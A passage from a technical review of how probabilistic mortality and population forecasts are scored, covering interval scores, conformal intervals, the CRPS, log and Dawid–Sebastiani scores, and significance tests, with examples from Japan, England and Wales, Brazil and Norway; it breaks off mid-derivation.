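The table shows the effect for a normal outcome with standard deviation σ and 95% intervals with the right centre but various widths.

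| Interval width relative to the correct one | Coverage | Width term | Expected penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 1.96σ | 6.92σ | 8.88σ |
| 0.8 | 88% | 3.14σ | 2.01σ | 5.14σ |
| 1 | 95% | 3.92σ | 0.76σ | 4.68σ |
| 1.2 | 98% | 4.70σ | 0.25σ | 4.96σ |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 7.84σ | under 0.01σ | 7.84σ |

Small errors in width raise the expected interval score only slightly, by 10% when the intervals are 20% too narrow and by 6% when they are 20% too wide. Large errors in either direction raise it substantially, whereas the coverage gap is 28 points for the narrowest intervals in the table and only 5 for the widest.

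The interval score can also rank methods that the coverage-and-width rule could not. In Shang's one-year forecasts for women, the weighted Hyndman–Ullah intervals contained every outcome, so their average score equals their average width, 10.8 years. The random walk's intervals were 2.0 years wide and missed 1.1% of the time, so they would score worse only if those misses fell more than about 80 years outside the interval on average. Lee–Miller would probably score better than both. If its errors were normal, its average score would be about 0.9 years, less than half the width of the random walk's intervals, although the two methods have almost the same coverage gap.

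The interval score can still mislead when the record is short. If 20 outcomes are independent, correct 95% intervals contain all of them 36% of the time. When they do, the average score equals the average width, and any competitor with narrower intervals and no misses scores better. In the table, misses account for 16% of the correct forecaster's expected score, but in a single record the penalty may be zero or several times its expected amount.

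### Intervals for the age distribution of deaths

Shang and Haberman applied the score to the age distribution of deaths, which is the number of a life table's 100,000 newborns who die at each age. As mortality falls, this distribution shifts toward older ages. Forecasting it is awkward because the numbers can't be negative and must add up to 100,000. Shang and Haberman used two transformations to remove these constraints. The log-ratio version takes the logarithm of the deaths at each age and subtracts the average logarithm over all ages. The cumulative version converts the share of newborns who have died by each age to a logit. The forecaster extrapolates the transformed curves and reverses the transformation, which gives an age distribution that satisfies the constraints.

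They tried three models with each transformation. The first treats men and women separately, the second forecasts them jointly, and the third, a multilevel model, combines a pattern shared by both sexes with a separate pattern for each. The data cover Japan in 1975–2022, split into three blocks of 16 years. They fitted the initial models to the first block, used the second (1991–2006) to set the width of the intervals, and tested the intervals on the third (2007–2022). In the second and third blocks they expanded the fitting period one year at a time and forecast up to 15 years ahead.

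*Forecasting age distribution of deaths across countries* applies the same two transformations to men and women in 24 countries, also with an expanding window. Like the Japanese study, it evaluates intervals by their coverage, the gap between empirical and nominal coverage, and the interval score. The gap is useful because coverage can be too high at some horizons and too low at others, and these errors can cancel out in the average. In Japan, one set of 80% intervals for women had an average coverage of 80.7%, but the average gap over the 15 horizons was 4.8 points.

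Shang and Haberman compared two ways of setting the interval width from the forecast errors of 1991–2006. The standard-deviation method calculates the standard deviation of the errors at each age and horizon, then finds one multiplier for all ages such that the chosen share of past errors lies within that many standard deviations of zero. The conformal method takes the absolute values of the past errors at each age and finds the value that 95% of them don't exceed. The interval is the point forecast plus or minus that value.

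The table gives results for 95% intervals from the multilevel model, which generally did best. Scores are in life-table deaths, averaged over ages and horizons.

| Population and transformation | Coverage: standard deviation | Coverage: conformal | Interval score: standard deviation | Interval score: conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, cumulative | 94.8% | 86.9% | 455 | 410 |
| Women, log-ratio | 95.4% | 88.6% | 453 | 336 |
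| Men, cumulative | 92.1% | 78.4% | 457 | 501 |
| Men, log-ratio | 93.9% | 85.3% | 460 | 369 |

The standard-deviation method has coverage closer to 95% in all four rows, but the conformal method has the better interval score in three of them. Across all three models, the standard-deviation method has the smaller coverage gap in 11 of 12 comparisons but the better interval score in only six.

The interval score counts width in every forecast, so intervals that miss too often can still have the better score if they are much narrower and the misses are small. Shang and Haberman describe the score as rewarding narrow intervals if and only if the nominal share of outcomes falls inside, but the formula has no such condition. If it did, the conformal method could hardly win with 87% coverage.

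The ranking of the two methods also varies by horizon. For women with the cumulative transformation, the standard-deviation method has a worse average score than the conformal method in the table but a better median over the 15 horizons, 325 against 371. The standard-deviation method must therefore score very poorly at a few horizons, most likely the longest. The number of past errors falls from 16 at one year ahead to two at fifteen. Those two errors tend to be nearly equal because they come from forecasts made in 1990 and 1991, which share 14 of their 15 years of shocks. Their standard deviation can be tiny even when both errors are large, so the multiplier has to make up for this. For men it rises from 2.3 at one year to 18.6 at fifteen, compared with 1.96 for a normal distribution with a known standard deviation. Multiplying such an unreliable standard deviation by 18.6 gives very wide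 intervals at some ages and very narrow ones at others. Shang and Haberman note the numerical instability at this horizon.

### Why the conformal guarantee fails for death rates

Conformal intervals are popular in machine learning because their coverage is guaranteed for any model and any distribution of errors. The guarantee assumes only that the past errors and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. With n past errors, the new error is therefore the largest with probability 1/(n + 1), so an interval that extends from the forecast by the size of the largest past error in each direction contains the new outcome with probability n/(n + 1).

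The method therefore needs at least 19 errors to reach 95% coverage. Shang and Haberman had at most 16 for each age, and only two at the longest horizon, where even the largest error gives coverage of 67%. By the same argument, coverage averaged over their 15 horizons could be at most 87%. The conformal intervals averaged 81% over the 12 combinations of sex, transformation and model, so most of the shortfall from 95% would have occurred even with exchangeable errors. Pooling errors from several ages would give a larger sample, but neighbouring ages share most of their shocks.

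The rest of the shortfall probably comes from errors that are not exchangeable. Errors can still be exchangeable when death rates follow a steady trend, if the model forecasts that trend correctly. But if mortality falls faster in the test years than it did in the calibration years, the test errors are mostly on one side and larger than the calibration errors. The test years here also include 2020–2022, when the pandemic changed mortality in ways that forecast errors from 1991–2006 could not reflect.

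The age distribution adds another difficulty because the number of deaths at each age changes over time. Suppose that 1,500 of 100,000 newborns die at age 95 in the calibration years and 3,000 in the test years, since more people survive to that age. If the forecasts are wrong by 5% in both periods, the typical error doubles from 75 deaths to 150, and an interval based on the earlier errors is half as wide as it should be. Calculating the errors on the transformed scale might reduce this problem, but Shang and Haberman measured them in deaths.

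Shang and Haberman acknowledge that conformal intervals rely on exchangeability and need more data than their study had. They also warn that for time series, coverage deteriorates as the forecast horizon increases. The standard-deviation method has no coverage guarantee, but it relies on a similar assumption, that the calibration and test years are alike.

The calibration years must also be separate from the test years. If a forecaster chooses the width so that 95% of the errors in 2007–2022 fall inside the interval, coverage in those years will be 95% however poor the model is. Even a forecast that death rates will double would reach 95% coverage if its intervals were wide enough.

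However, using separate blocks leaves less data for fitting. Only 16 of the 48 Japanese years were available for the first fit, and models fitted to short periods have larger errors in the drift. The calibration errors come from models fitted to 16–31 years, while the test forecasts come from models fitted to 32 or more. The intervals may therefore be somewhat too wide for the later models, which would partly offset an increase in errors from a changing trend.

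Calibrating intervals on past errors can still be better than relying on the model's own formula. In another test, on Australian death rates, Shang and Haberman compared their standard-deviation method, which calibrates intervals this way, with the usual Hyndman–Ullah intervals, which assume normal errors and add up the variances. The usual 80% intervals contained 57% of men's smoothed rates one year ahead and 37% ten years ahead. Shang and Haberman found better coverage with their method.

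### Two quantiles and a choice of units

The interval score depends only on the two limits of the interval. Suppose two forecasters both put the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of a death rate at 9 and 11 per 1,000, but one has a median of 9.3 and the other a median of 10.7. They receive the same score whatever the outcome, although an insurer relying on the medians would expect about 15% more deaths with the second. The score is proper but not strictly proper, because every distribution with the right two quantiles has the best possible expected score. Scoring intervals at several levels, as the weighted interval score does for weekly forecasts, reduces the problem, and the CRPS uses the whole distribution.

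Averaging the interval score can also hide asymmetric errors. The score gives the same penalty to an outcome 0.5 above the interval as to one 0.5 below it, but a pension fund loses money only when mortality is lower than expected. The formula has a separate penalty term for each side, so a fund can examine them individually. Coverage figures usually don't show on which side the misses fell, a limitation that Shang and colleagues mention for their own comparison.

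Like the mean absolute error, the score is in the units of the quantity forecast, so high-mortality ages dominate an average over ages. If the log death rate is equally uncertain at 40 and 90, and the rate at 90 is 200 times as high, the best possible expected score at 90 is also 200 times as large. If one model's expected score is ten times the best possible at 40 and equal to the best possible at 90, and another's is equal to the best possible at 40 and 5% worse at 90, the first model has the better average over the two ages.

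For life-table deaths, the ages near the peak of the distribution dominate the average score instead, because several thousand of the 100,000 newborns die at each of these ages and hardly any die at age 10 or 105. This is an advantage over raw death rates, for which errors above age 100 can decide the ranking, as they did in the Australian comparison of point forecasts. But Shang and Haberman's average scores still mainly measure how well the models forecast deaths in old age.

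One remedy is to score the logarithm of the death rate. The 97.5% quantile of the log rate is the logarithm of the 97.5% quantile of the rate, so the forecaster can take logarithms of the two limits and the score remains proper. A 95% interval of 9 to 11 per 1,000 is then as wide as one of 0.9 to 1.1 per 1,000. Childhood ages therefore get as much weight as old ages, which is also a drawback of point errors on the log scale.

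Another option is to divide the score at each age by a typical score for that age, such as the average score of a simple benchmark model, before averaging over ages. The divisor should come from years before the test period. If it depends on outcomes in the test years, forecasters may get a better expected score by reporting a forecast they don't believe.

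## Log score and CRPS: forecasts of death counts

The log score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and the Dawid–Sebastiani score use more of the forecast distribution than the interval score, which uses only two quantiles. *Bayesian mortality forecasting with a Conway–Maxwell–Poisson specification* (Wong and Valdez, 2026) computes all three for forecasts of the number of male deaths at each age in England and Wales. It fits six models to data for ages 0–99 in 1961–2002 and tests them on the 1,900 combinations of age and year in 2003–2021.

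Three of the six are standard Lee–Carter models and the other three add a cohort effect. Within each group, the models differ only in how the number of deaths varies around its expected value. One assumes a Poisson distribution, one a negative binomial and one a Conway–Maxwell–Poisson.

### How much a death count varies by chance

The 10% chance error mentioned earlier for a cell with 100 deaths comes from the Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A count with an expected value of D therefore has a relative standard deviation of 1/√D. Chance alone moves the observed rate by about 32% when 10 deaths are expected and by about 1% when 10,000 are expected.

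A Lee–Carter interval that allows only for shocks to the index is an interval for the underlying rate. With the American figures used earlier, a typical one-year shock changes the rate by 3.3% at an age with a response of 0.05. Even when the forecast of the underlying rate is equally good, a correct 95% interval for that rate contains the observed rate about 94% of the time if 10,000 deaths are expected, 46% if 100 are, and 16% if 10 are.

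To forecast observed deaths, a simulation draws a death rate for each possible future, multiplies it by the person-years lived at that age, and then draws a number of deaths with that expected value. Wong and Valdez used the actual person-years from the test years, so errors in population forecasts don't affect their scores.

The Poisson distribution usually allows too little variation. In the fitting data, 27% of cells differed from the Poisson Lee–Carter model by more than a threshold that only 5% should have exceeded. After Wong and Valdez added a cohort effect, 11% still exceeded it. They attribute the extra variation to differences in smoking, income and other risks among people of the same age. That can't be the whole explanation, because if people die independently, differences in their risks make the total slightly less variable than a Poisson count. Influences that many people share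 in the same year, such as a severe flu season, are a more likely cause.

The two alternatives to the Poisson model add variation in different ways:

$$\text{negative binomial: } \operatorname{Var}(D)=\mu\left(1+\frac{\mu}{\phi}\right)\qquad \text{Conway–Maxwell–Poisson: } \operatorname{Var}(D)\approx\frac{\mu}{\nu}$$

Here μ is the expected number of deaths, and the model estimates φ or ν from the data. Without a cohort effect, Wong and Valdez estimated ν at 0.237, which makes the variance 4.2 times the mean. Adding a cohort effect raised the estimate to 0.578 and lowered the variance to 1.7 times the mean, so much of what had looked like random variation was a cohort effect. The table shows the relative standard deviation of a count under each assumption, with φ set to 1,000 for illustration.

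| Expected deaths | Poisson | Negative binomial, φ = 1,000 | Variance 4.2 times the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 32% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 10% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 3.3% | 2.1% |

The negative binomial adds most of its variation where deaths are numerous, while the Conway–Maxwell–Poisson distribution widens the intervals by the same factor everywhere. This matches Wong and Valdez's forecasts, where the negative binomial gave wider intervals than the Conway–Maxwell–Poisson at old ages and narrower ones at young ages.

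### Three scores for a whole distribution

Lower is better for all three scores. If f is the density that the forecast gives to each possible outcome, or the probability in the case of a count, the log score for an outcome y is

$$\text{LogS}=-\log f(y)$$

Only the probability of what actually happened matters. The Dawid–Sebastiani score needs just the forecast's mean μ and variance σ²:

$$\text{DSS}=\log\sigma^2+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

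For a normal forecast, the Dawid–Sebastiani score is twice the log score minus a constant, so the two scores rank normal forecasts identically. For other distributions it is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts with the same mean and variance get the same score even if their shapes differ.

The CRPS compares the forecast's cumulative distribution F with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

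$$\text{CRPS}=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbb{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

The CRPS adds up a squared error for every threshold z, as Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. Each error is the difference between the forecast probability that the outcome won't exceed z and what happened, coded as 1 if the outcome didn't exceed z and 0 if it did. The CRPS is in the units of the outcome, here deaths.

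Most mortality forecasts exist only as simulated futures, and the integral is then awkward. Keilman (2020), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Population Forecasts*, uses an equivalent formula, in which X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast:

$$\text{CRPS}=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

Suppose five simulated paths give 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110 deaths, and 112 people die. The distances to the outcome are 22, 17, 12, 7 and 2, which average 12. The mean distance between paths, over all 25 ordered pairs including each path with itself, is 8. The CRPS is the first mean minus half the second, or 12 − 4 = 8 deaths. If all five paths had given 100 deaths, the second term would be zero and the CRPS would be 12, the absolute error. The CRPS is therefore directly comparable with the mean absolute error of a point forecast. Five paths are too few in practice because including each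 path's zero distance to itself makes the second term a fifth too small on average. With 500 paths the shortfall is 0.2%.

The CRPS is also twice the average quantile loss over all levels from 0 to 1. If q is the forecast quantile at level τ and y is the outcome, the quantile loss is τ(y − q) when y is above q and (1 − τ)(q − y) when it is below. At the median this is half the absolute error. Coelho (2026) notes in *Comparing tail forecasts* that the interval score is 2/α times the sum of the quantile losses at the interval's two limits.

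### When the outcome is far in the tail

The scores differ most after a large miss. This table gives them for a normal forecast with a standard deviation of 1.

| Distance from the forecast mean, in standard deviations | Log score | Dawid–Sebastiani score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 8.92 | 16 | 3.44 |
| 8 | 32.92 | 64 | 7.44 |

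When the outcome is far from the forecast mean, doubling the error roughly doubles the CRPS but quadruples the Dawid–Sebastiani score and the part of the log score that depends on the outcome. A single outcome eight standard deviations from the mean adds 1.6 to the average log score of 20 forecasts, more than the expected score of a correct forecast, 1.42.

Keilman's evaluation of a population forecast for France shows the effect on real data. The forecast had very narrow intervals for the first few years, and it started from a 2003 population that a later revision of the statistics showed was 467,000 too low. Its Dawid–Sebastiani score for 2005 was 49.6, but fell to 5.2 when Keilman shifted the forecast up by 467,000. A variance-based score, which like the CRPS doesn't divide the error by the forecast's standard deviation, improved only slightly.

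The right score depends on how much harm an unexpected outcome would do. Giving a probability of one in a million to something that then happens is a serious mistake, and the log score penalizes it heavily. But one such year can determine the result of a whole comparison, and with death rates, that year may be a pandemic that none of the models could have predicted.

The CRPS and the Dawid–Sebastiani score can be computed from simulated values alone, but the log score requires a density, which software commonly estimates by smoothing those values. With 10,000 draws from a normal distribution and a standard amount of smoothing, an outcome one standard deviation beyond the largest draw gets a log score of about 26, compared with 12.7 under the exact density. For count models, the forecaster can avoid smoothing by computing the exact probability of the observed count under each simulated set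 of parameters and averaging these probabilities.

### Do the three scores agree?

The table gives the average scores of Wong and Valdez's six models for 2003–2021.

| Model | Log score | CRPS | Dawid–Sebastiani score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee–Carter, Poisson | 10.82 | 235.62 | 15.37 |
| Lee–Carter, negative binomial | 9.05 | 254.97 | 13.91 |
| Lee–Carter, Conway–Maxwell–Poisson | 7.20 | 227.60 | 12.71 |
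| With cohort effect, Poisson | 15.57 | 153.95 | 15.34 |
| With cohort effect, negative binomial | 13.86 | 153.32 | 14.32 |
| With cohort effect, Conway–Maxwell–Poisson | 8.95 | 151.85 | 13.29 |

The Conway–Maxwell–Poisson version ranks first on all three scores, with and without a cohort effect, which supports Wong and Valdez's main conclusion. Most other comparisons depend on the score. Without a cohort effect, the negative binomial model beats the Poisson on the log score and the Dawid–Sebastiani score but has the worst CRPS. The CRPS is measured in deaths, so the old ages dominate its average, and the negative binomial's intervals are widest at those ages.

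The disagreement about the cohort effect is more important. Adding the effect cuts the CRPS by 33–40% but makes the log score worse under all three distributions. It also makes the Dawid–Sebastiani score worse under two of them and barely changes it under the Poisson. The best of the six models therefore has a cohort effect according to the CRPS, but not according to the log score or the Dawid–Sebastiani score.

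Wong and Valdez report that the cohort models have less biased forecasts and narrower intervals, which would explain both results. The cohort models' forecasts are closer to the outcome, measured in deaths, but when they miss, the outcome lies further out in the forecast's tail. Smoothing may exaggerate this. If the forecasts were normal, the log score would be half the Dawid–Sebastiani score plus 0.92. This gives 7.27 for the Conway–Maxwell–Poisson model without a cohort effect, close to the reported 7.20, but 8.59 for the Poisson model with a cohort effect, against a reported 15.57. Wong and Valdez computed the scores from simulated counts, so much of the gap for the Poisson model probably comes from outcomes beyond the range of the simulations.

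The pandemic may also have contributed, because the reported scores pool all 19 test years, including 2020 and 2021, when death rates were unusually high. The cohort effect raises the Poisson model's log score by an average of 4.75 per cell, or about 9,000 points over 1,900 cells. An average increase of 45 points in the 200 cells from 2020 and 2021 would be enough to produce that total.

Scoring only the extreme years would reward forecasters who always predict disaster. Lerch and colleagues simulated a forecaster who knew the right distribution and an "extremist" who added a constant 2.5 to the same forecast. Over all outcomes, the first forecaster's mean absolute error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.16 against 1.35.

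Like the interval score, the CRPS grows with the size of the quantity forecast. In *A penalized distributed lag non-linear Lee-Carter framework for regional weekly mortality forecasting*, one model's CRPS rises from 1.66 at ages 50–54 to 2.49 at ages 60–64, a larger difference than that between the six models at ages 50–54, which all score between 1.65 and 1.72. The log score is less affected, since changing the units adds the same constant to every model's score.

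### Best fit, poor forecast: a Brazilian pension fund

Chance variation is largest in small populations. *Analyzing Pension Fund Mortality with Gaussian Processes in a Sub Population Framework* (De Melo, Ludkovski and Targino, 2025) studies a Brazilian fund with 4,113 male pensioners aged 60–89 in 2018. Between zero and seven of them died at each age that year. The fund's death rates are about half the national ones, so most of the eight models multiply the national rate by an estimated ratio. Two models, GP-S1 and GP-S2, use a Gaussian process without the national rates. The process treats rates at neighbouring ages as correlated and so produces a smooth curve. GP-S1 smooths over age only, while GP-S2 smooths over age and calendar year and includes a time trend.

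De Melo and colleagues left out each year from 2013 to 2019 in turn, fitted the models to the other six, and scored their predictions for the omitted year. They used the log score and the ranked probability score, a version of the CRPS for counts that adds up the squared differences between the predicted and observed cumulative distributions at each possible number of deaths. The table shows four of the eight models.

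| Model | Ranked probability score, fitted years | Ranked probability score, year left out | Log score, fitted years | Log score, year left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ratio for all ages | 0.770 | 0.662 | 1.593 | 1.428 |
| Separate ratio at each age | 0.730 | 0.665 | 1.543 | 1.433 |
| GP-S1 | 0.718 | 0.649 | 1.548 | 1.413 |
| GP-S2 | 0.620 | 0.667 | 1.377 | 1.428 |

GP-S2 has by far the best scores in the fitted years. In the years left out, GP-S1 is best on both scores, while GP-S2 is seventh of the eight models on the ranked probability score and ties for fourth on the log score. De Melo and colleagues conclude that GP-S2 overfits, meaning that it follows chance variation in the fitted deaths that doesn't recur in other years.

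Comparisons between columns are less reliable, because the two columns probably don't rest on the same calculation. Both average over the same seven years, yet all the other models score better in the years left out than in the fitted years, when a model should normally do better on data it was fitted to. In the years left out, the single ratio ties for fourth on both scores, so De Melo and colleagues' claim that every other model vastly outperforms it doesn't hold there.

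### Why leaving out single years is not a forecast test

When de Melo and colleagues left out 2016, they fitted the models to 2017, 2018 and 2019 as well as to the earlier years, so estimating 2016 meant filling a gap. Under a random walk with yearly shocks of standard deviation σ, the best estimate of a missing year is the average of its two neighbours, and its error has a standard deviation of 0.71σ. The error's standard deviation is σ for a one-year forecast and 3.2σ for a ten-year forecast, even if the drift is known.

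More seriously, such a test can't reveal a wrong trend. The average of the two neighbouring years is right on average whatever the drift, because the drift from the earlier year cancels the drift to the later one. GP-S2's estimated trend is a fall of 0.078 a year in the log death rate, against 0.016 for the national population. Over twenty years, these trends would reduce death rates by 79% and 27%. De Melo and colleagues call the fund's trend unrealistic and advise against using such models for long projections, but their scores hardly test it, because only one of the seven years left out, 2019, has no later year in the fitting data.

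Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, describe leave-one-out scores as overly optimistic when the task is to predict the future. They recommend leaving out all the later years as well, which makes the test a backtest.

Barigou, Goffard and colleagues (2021) applied this idea in *Bayesian model averaging for mortality forecasting using leave-future-out validation*, with data on men aged 50–90 in France, the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan. They fitted five models to 1979–1998, used the log scores of their forecasts for 1999–2008 to weight them, and tested the weighted forecasts on 2009–2018. For Japan, the usual Bayesian method, which weights models by their fit to past data, gave all the weight to the Renshaw–Haberman model, while weighting by the total log score of the forecasts gave it all to the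 age–period–cohort model.

These extreme weights arise partly because the calculation treats cells as independent tests. A model's weight is proportional to the exponential of minus its total log score. With 41 ages and ten years there are 410 cells, so an average advantage of only 0.02 per cell makes a model's weight about 3,600 times as large. The evidence is much weaker than that, because all 410 cells come from one jump-off year. Stacking, which instead chooses the mixture of models with the best log score, split the Japanese weight between three models.

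### Poisson deviance in small groups

Many studies forecast a death rate for each age without a full distribution, and they can still take chance variation into account. Poisson deviance does this by scoring the observed number of deaths D against the expected number D̂, which is the forecast rate times the person-years:

$$\text{dev}=2\left(\hat D-D+D\log\frac{D}{\hat D}\right)$$

The Poisson deviance is twice the difference between the forecast's Poisson log score and the log score of a forecast that matched the observed count exactly. If the forecast rates are right and deaths follow a Poisson distribution, the deviance averages close to 1 per cell unless the counts are very small. If the forecast is 10% above the observed number, the deviance is 0.09 when 10 people die and 94 when 10,000 do. Chance could easily produce a 10% gap in the first case but not in the second, a difference that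 raw and log errors don't reflect.

Lindholm and Pittarello (2026) scored forecasts for small groups this way in *Forecasting sub-population mortality using credibility theory*. Their method combines the forecast for the whole population with the same forecast multiplied by the group's past ratio of observed to expected deaths. The weight on the group's own experience at each age is

$$z=\frac{\text{expected deaths}}{1/V+\text{expected deaths}}$$

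where the expected deaths are those in all the fitted years and V is the variance of the true ratio between groups. With V = 0.05, a group with 20 expected deaths gets a weight of one half, and a group with 200 gets 0.91.

Lindholm and Pittarello tested the method on simulated groups based on Italian mortality, with cohorts of 5,000 and 500 people drawn from a population of 100,000 per cohort. They forecast one year ahead, then added that year to the fitting data and repeated the process, six times in all. They ran this test on 30 simulated data sets. At younger ages, where few people die, the combined forecast did about as well as the forecast for the whole population. At old ages, the forecast adjusted by the group's own ratio was better than the population forecast, and the combined forecast matched it. Fitting a separate Lee–Carter model to each small group was usually worse than adjusting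 the national forecast.

The simulation favours the method by keeping each group's ratio constant over time, as the method assumes. In the Brazilian fund, however, the gap with the national population seemed to be widening. The 30 data sets show how much the scores vary with chance in the number of deaths, but they all follow the same history of Italian death rates, so they don't show how the ranking would change under a different national trend.

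### When is a difference in scores more than noise?

The differences between models in these studies are often small. In England and Wales, with a cohort effect, the Conway–Maxwell–Poisson model's CRPS is only 1% better than the negative binomial's. The usual way to judge such a gap is the Diebold–Mariano test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It works with any score. For each test year t, the forecaster averages each model's score over ages and takes the difference d between the two models. If both models are equally good, the mean difference should be close to zero relative to its standard error. For forecasts h years ahead, the statistic is

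$$DM=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left(\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k\right)/n}}$$

where n is the number of test years, γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γₖ is the covariance between differences k years apart. The covariances are there because overlapping forecasts share shocks. In a large sample, a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

Averaging over ages first is important, because the 1,900 cells are not independent tests.

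Small samples need a correction, which Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed in 1997. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) gives the common version, which multiplies the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

and compares the result with a Student t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For 20 one-year forecasts the factor is 0.97, and the mean difference must be about half the standard deviation of the yearly differences to be significant. For 20 ten-year forecasts the factor is 0.52, so the uncorrected statistic must exceed 4. If there are only as many forecasts as years in the horizon, such as ten forecasts ten years ahead, the factor is exactly zero and no difference can ever be significant.

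Covariances are also hard to estimate at long horizons. A ten-year horizon needs nine of them from perhaps 20 differences, and their sum can make the estimated variance negative, which leaves the statistic undefined. The Newey–West method avoids this by giving covariances between more distant years less weight, but simulations in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* (2020) found that it tended to reject too often even with 100 or more observations. A test that splits the period into blocks and compares the block averages was closer to the nominal rate, but with two blocks the t statistic has to exceed 12.7. Economists also have far more data than mortality forecasters. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) applies the small-sample correction because it treats 204–208 observations as modest, whereas 20 test years is long for a mortality backtest.

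A short record can also make the test favour the wrong model. Suppose model A has narrower intervals than model B and scores 0.1 better in each of nine ordinary years. The differences hardly vary, so the standard error is close to zero and A appears significantly better. If A scores 2.0 worse in the tenth year, its average becomes 0.11 worse than B's, and the statistic is 0.55, far from significant.

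Coelho proves a general version of this for interval and quantile scores. When there are no misses, the narrower intervals score better, and the test tends to find the difference significant whichever forecast is actually better. How much a comparison of intervals can reveal depends on the number of misses, not the number of years. If a forecaster's 95% intervals contain only 90% of outcomes, a record of 20 independent years has no misses 12% of the time, and in nearly all of those records the test would find these intervals significantly better than correct ones. Coelho found that the usual small-sample corrections don't fix this, but a version of the test that resamples the data largely does.

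Running the test separately for each age and region adds little evidence. *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints* (2025) reports such tests for American death rates, comparing forecasts before and after an adjustment that makes them consistent with each other. For the country and its nine census divisions, 28 of the 30 p-values are below 0.05 at ages 25–40, but only 13 of the 30 are at ages 5–20, where few people die and the scores are noisier. These p-values aren't independent, because the national figures include the divisions and the same calendar years affect every region.

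## Published forecasts checked twenty years later: Norway

Nearly all the forecasts scored so far came from backtests by researchers who had usually seen the later death rates before they chose a model. Anyone who now backtests a Norwegian forecast from 1990 would hardly consider a model with a ceiling on life expectancy, because they know it kept rising. But Keilman's *Increasing (but insufficient?) optimism about future life expectancy* reports that the official Norwegian forecast of 1990 held life expectancy constant after 2010, and that Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden also assumed ceilings in forecasts of the 1990s.

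Forecasters who publish in advance have no such hindsight, because they fix the model and the stated probabilities before the outcome occurs. They must also use the data available at the time, including any errors. The drawback is that evaluators have to wait for the outcomes. Writing in 2020, Keilman knew of no earlier study that had scored probabilistic population forecasts in this way. The earlier studies that used scoring rules had all tested forecasts on a held-out part of a record that was already complete.

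### Three thousand futures from 2003

The forecasts he scored came from Uncertain Population of Europe, an EU-funded project whose final report is the European Commission's *Changing Population of Europe* (2005). The researchers simulated the population of each of 18 countries 3,000 times, from 1 January 2003 to 2050, with different random death rates, birth rates and migration each time. They set the amount of randomness using time-series models, interviews with experts and the errors of past official forecasts. In those official forecasts, the absolute error in life expectancy grew by about 0.2 years for each additional year ahead, at horizons of 10 to 25 years.

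The central mortality forecast assumed that each country's rate of decline would move towards a European average by 2030. It put Norwegian life expectancy at 78.0 years for men and 82.6 for women in 2010, rising to 83.7 and 87.9 in 2049. Linear interpolation gives 79.9 for men and 84.4 for women in 2023. The actual figures were 81.4 and 84.6, according to Statistics Norway's *Norway's 2024 national population projections* (2024), so the central forecast was about 1.5 years too low for men and 0.2 years too low for women.

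The pandemic made the forecast for women more accurate. Norwegian life expectancy in 2023 had only returned to about its 2019 level, according to Science Norway's *Life expectancy is increasing again* (2024). At its 2002–2019 pace, it would have risen by about 0.7 years over those four years.

### An error in the starting population

Keilman compared the forecasts for France, the Netherlands and Norway with population counts up to 2019. The French forecast had by far the worst early scores, mainly because of an error in its starting population. Eurostat's figure for 2003, available in 2004, was 59.635 million, but the French statistics office later revised it to 60.102 million. Such revisions are common in countries without a population register.

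The Dawid–Sebastiani scores for 2005 in the previous section, with and without this error, imply that the forecast's standard deviation for that year was about 110,000 people, less than a quarter of the error. After Keilman's correction, the French scores for 2018 are close to the Dutch ones. But even the corrected forecast missed the 2005 population by about three standard deviations, so the starting population was not the only problem.

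Keilman recommends treating the starting population as random too. If the French forecasters had given it a standard deviation of 300,000, the uncorrected forecast would have missed the 2005 population by about 2.5 standard deviations instead of seven. Someone backtesting from 2003 today would start from the revised figure, so this error would not appear. Backtests therefore tend to understate the errors in real forecasts.

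Death rates have the same kind of error, because a population count that is 1% too low makes the death rate 1% too high. In France the revisions were about 1% in most age groups but under 0.5% at ages 80 and over, where most deaths occur.

### Two forecasts for Norway

Norway's population counts needed little correction, but its forecasters did not expect the labour immigration that followed the European Union's 2004 enlargement. Both the 2003 forecast and an older probabilistic forecast from 1996 underestimated the total population from about 2005 onward. The table gives Keilman's scores for both forecasts, adjusted for population size, with lower scores being better.

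| Score | 1996 forecast, 15 years ahead (2011) | 1996 forecast, 22 years ahead (2018) | 2003 forecast, 15 years ahead (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval score (80% interval) | 0.231 | 0.564 | 0.513 |
| Variance-based score, × 1,000 | 4.87 | 17.55 | 6.57 |
| Dawid–Sebastiani score | −3.75 | −1.53 | 2.07 |

Keilman concluded that the 2003 forecast performed better because its intervals were narrower. For 2018, the 2003 forecast is better on the first two scores, but the 1996 forecast is better on the Dawid–Sebastiani score. At an equal horizon of 15 years, the 1996 forecast is better on all three. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the first sets a 15-year forecast against a 22-year one, and the second includes about seven years of high immigration for the 1996 forecast but about fourteen for the 2003 forecast.

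### A score that rewards false certainty

The variance-based score in the table adds the variance of the forecast to the squared error of its mean:

$$\text{VS}=\sigma^2+(\mu-y)^2$$

This looks reasonable, since it rewards forecasts for being narrow and for being close to the outcome. But suppose the outcome Y really has mean m and variance v. The expected score is then

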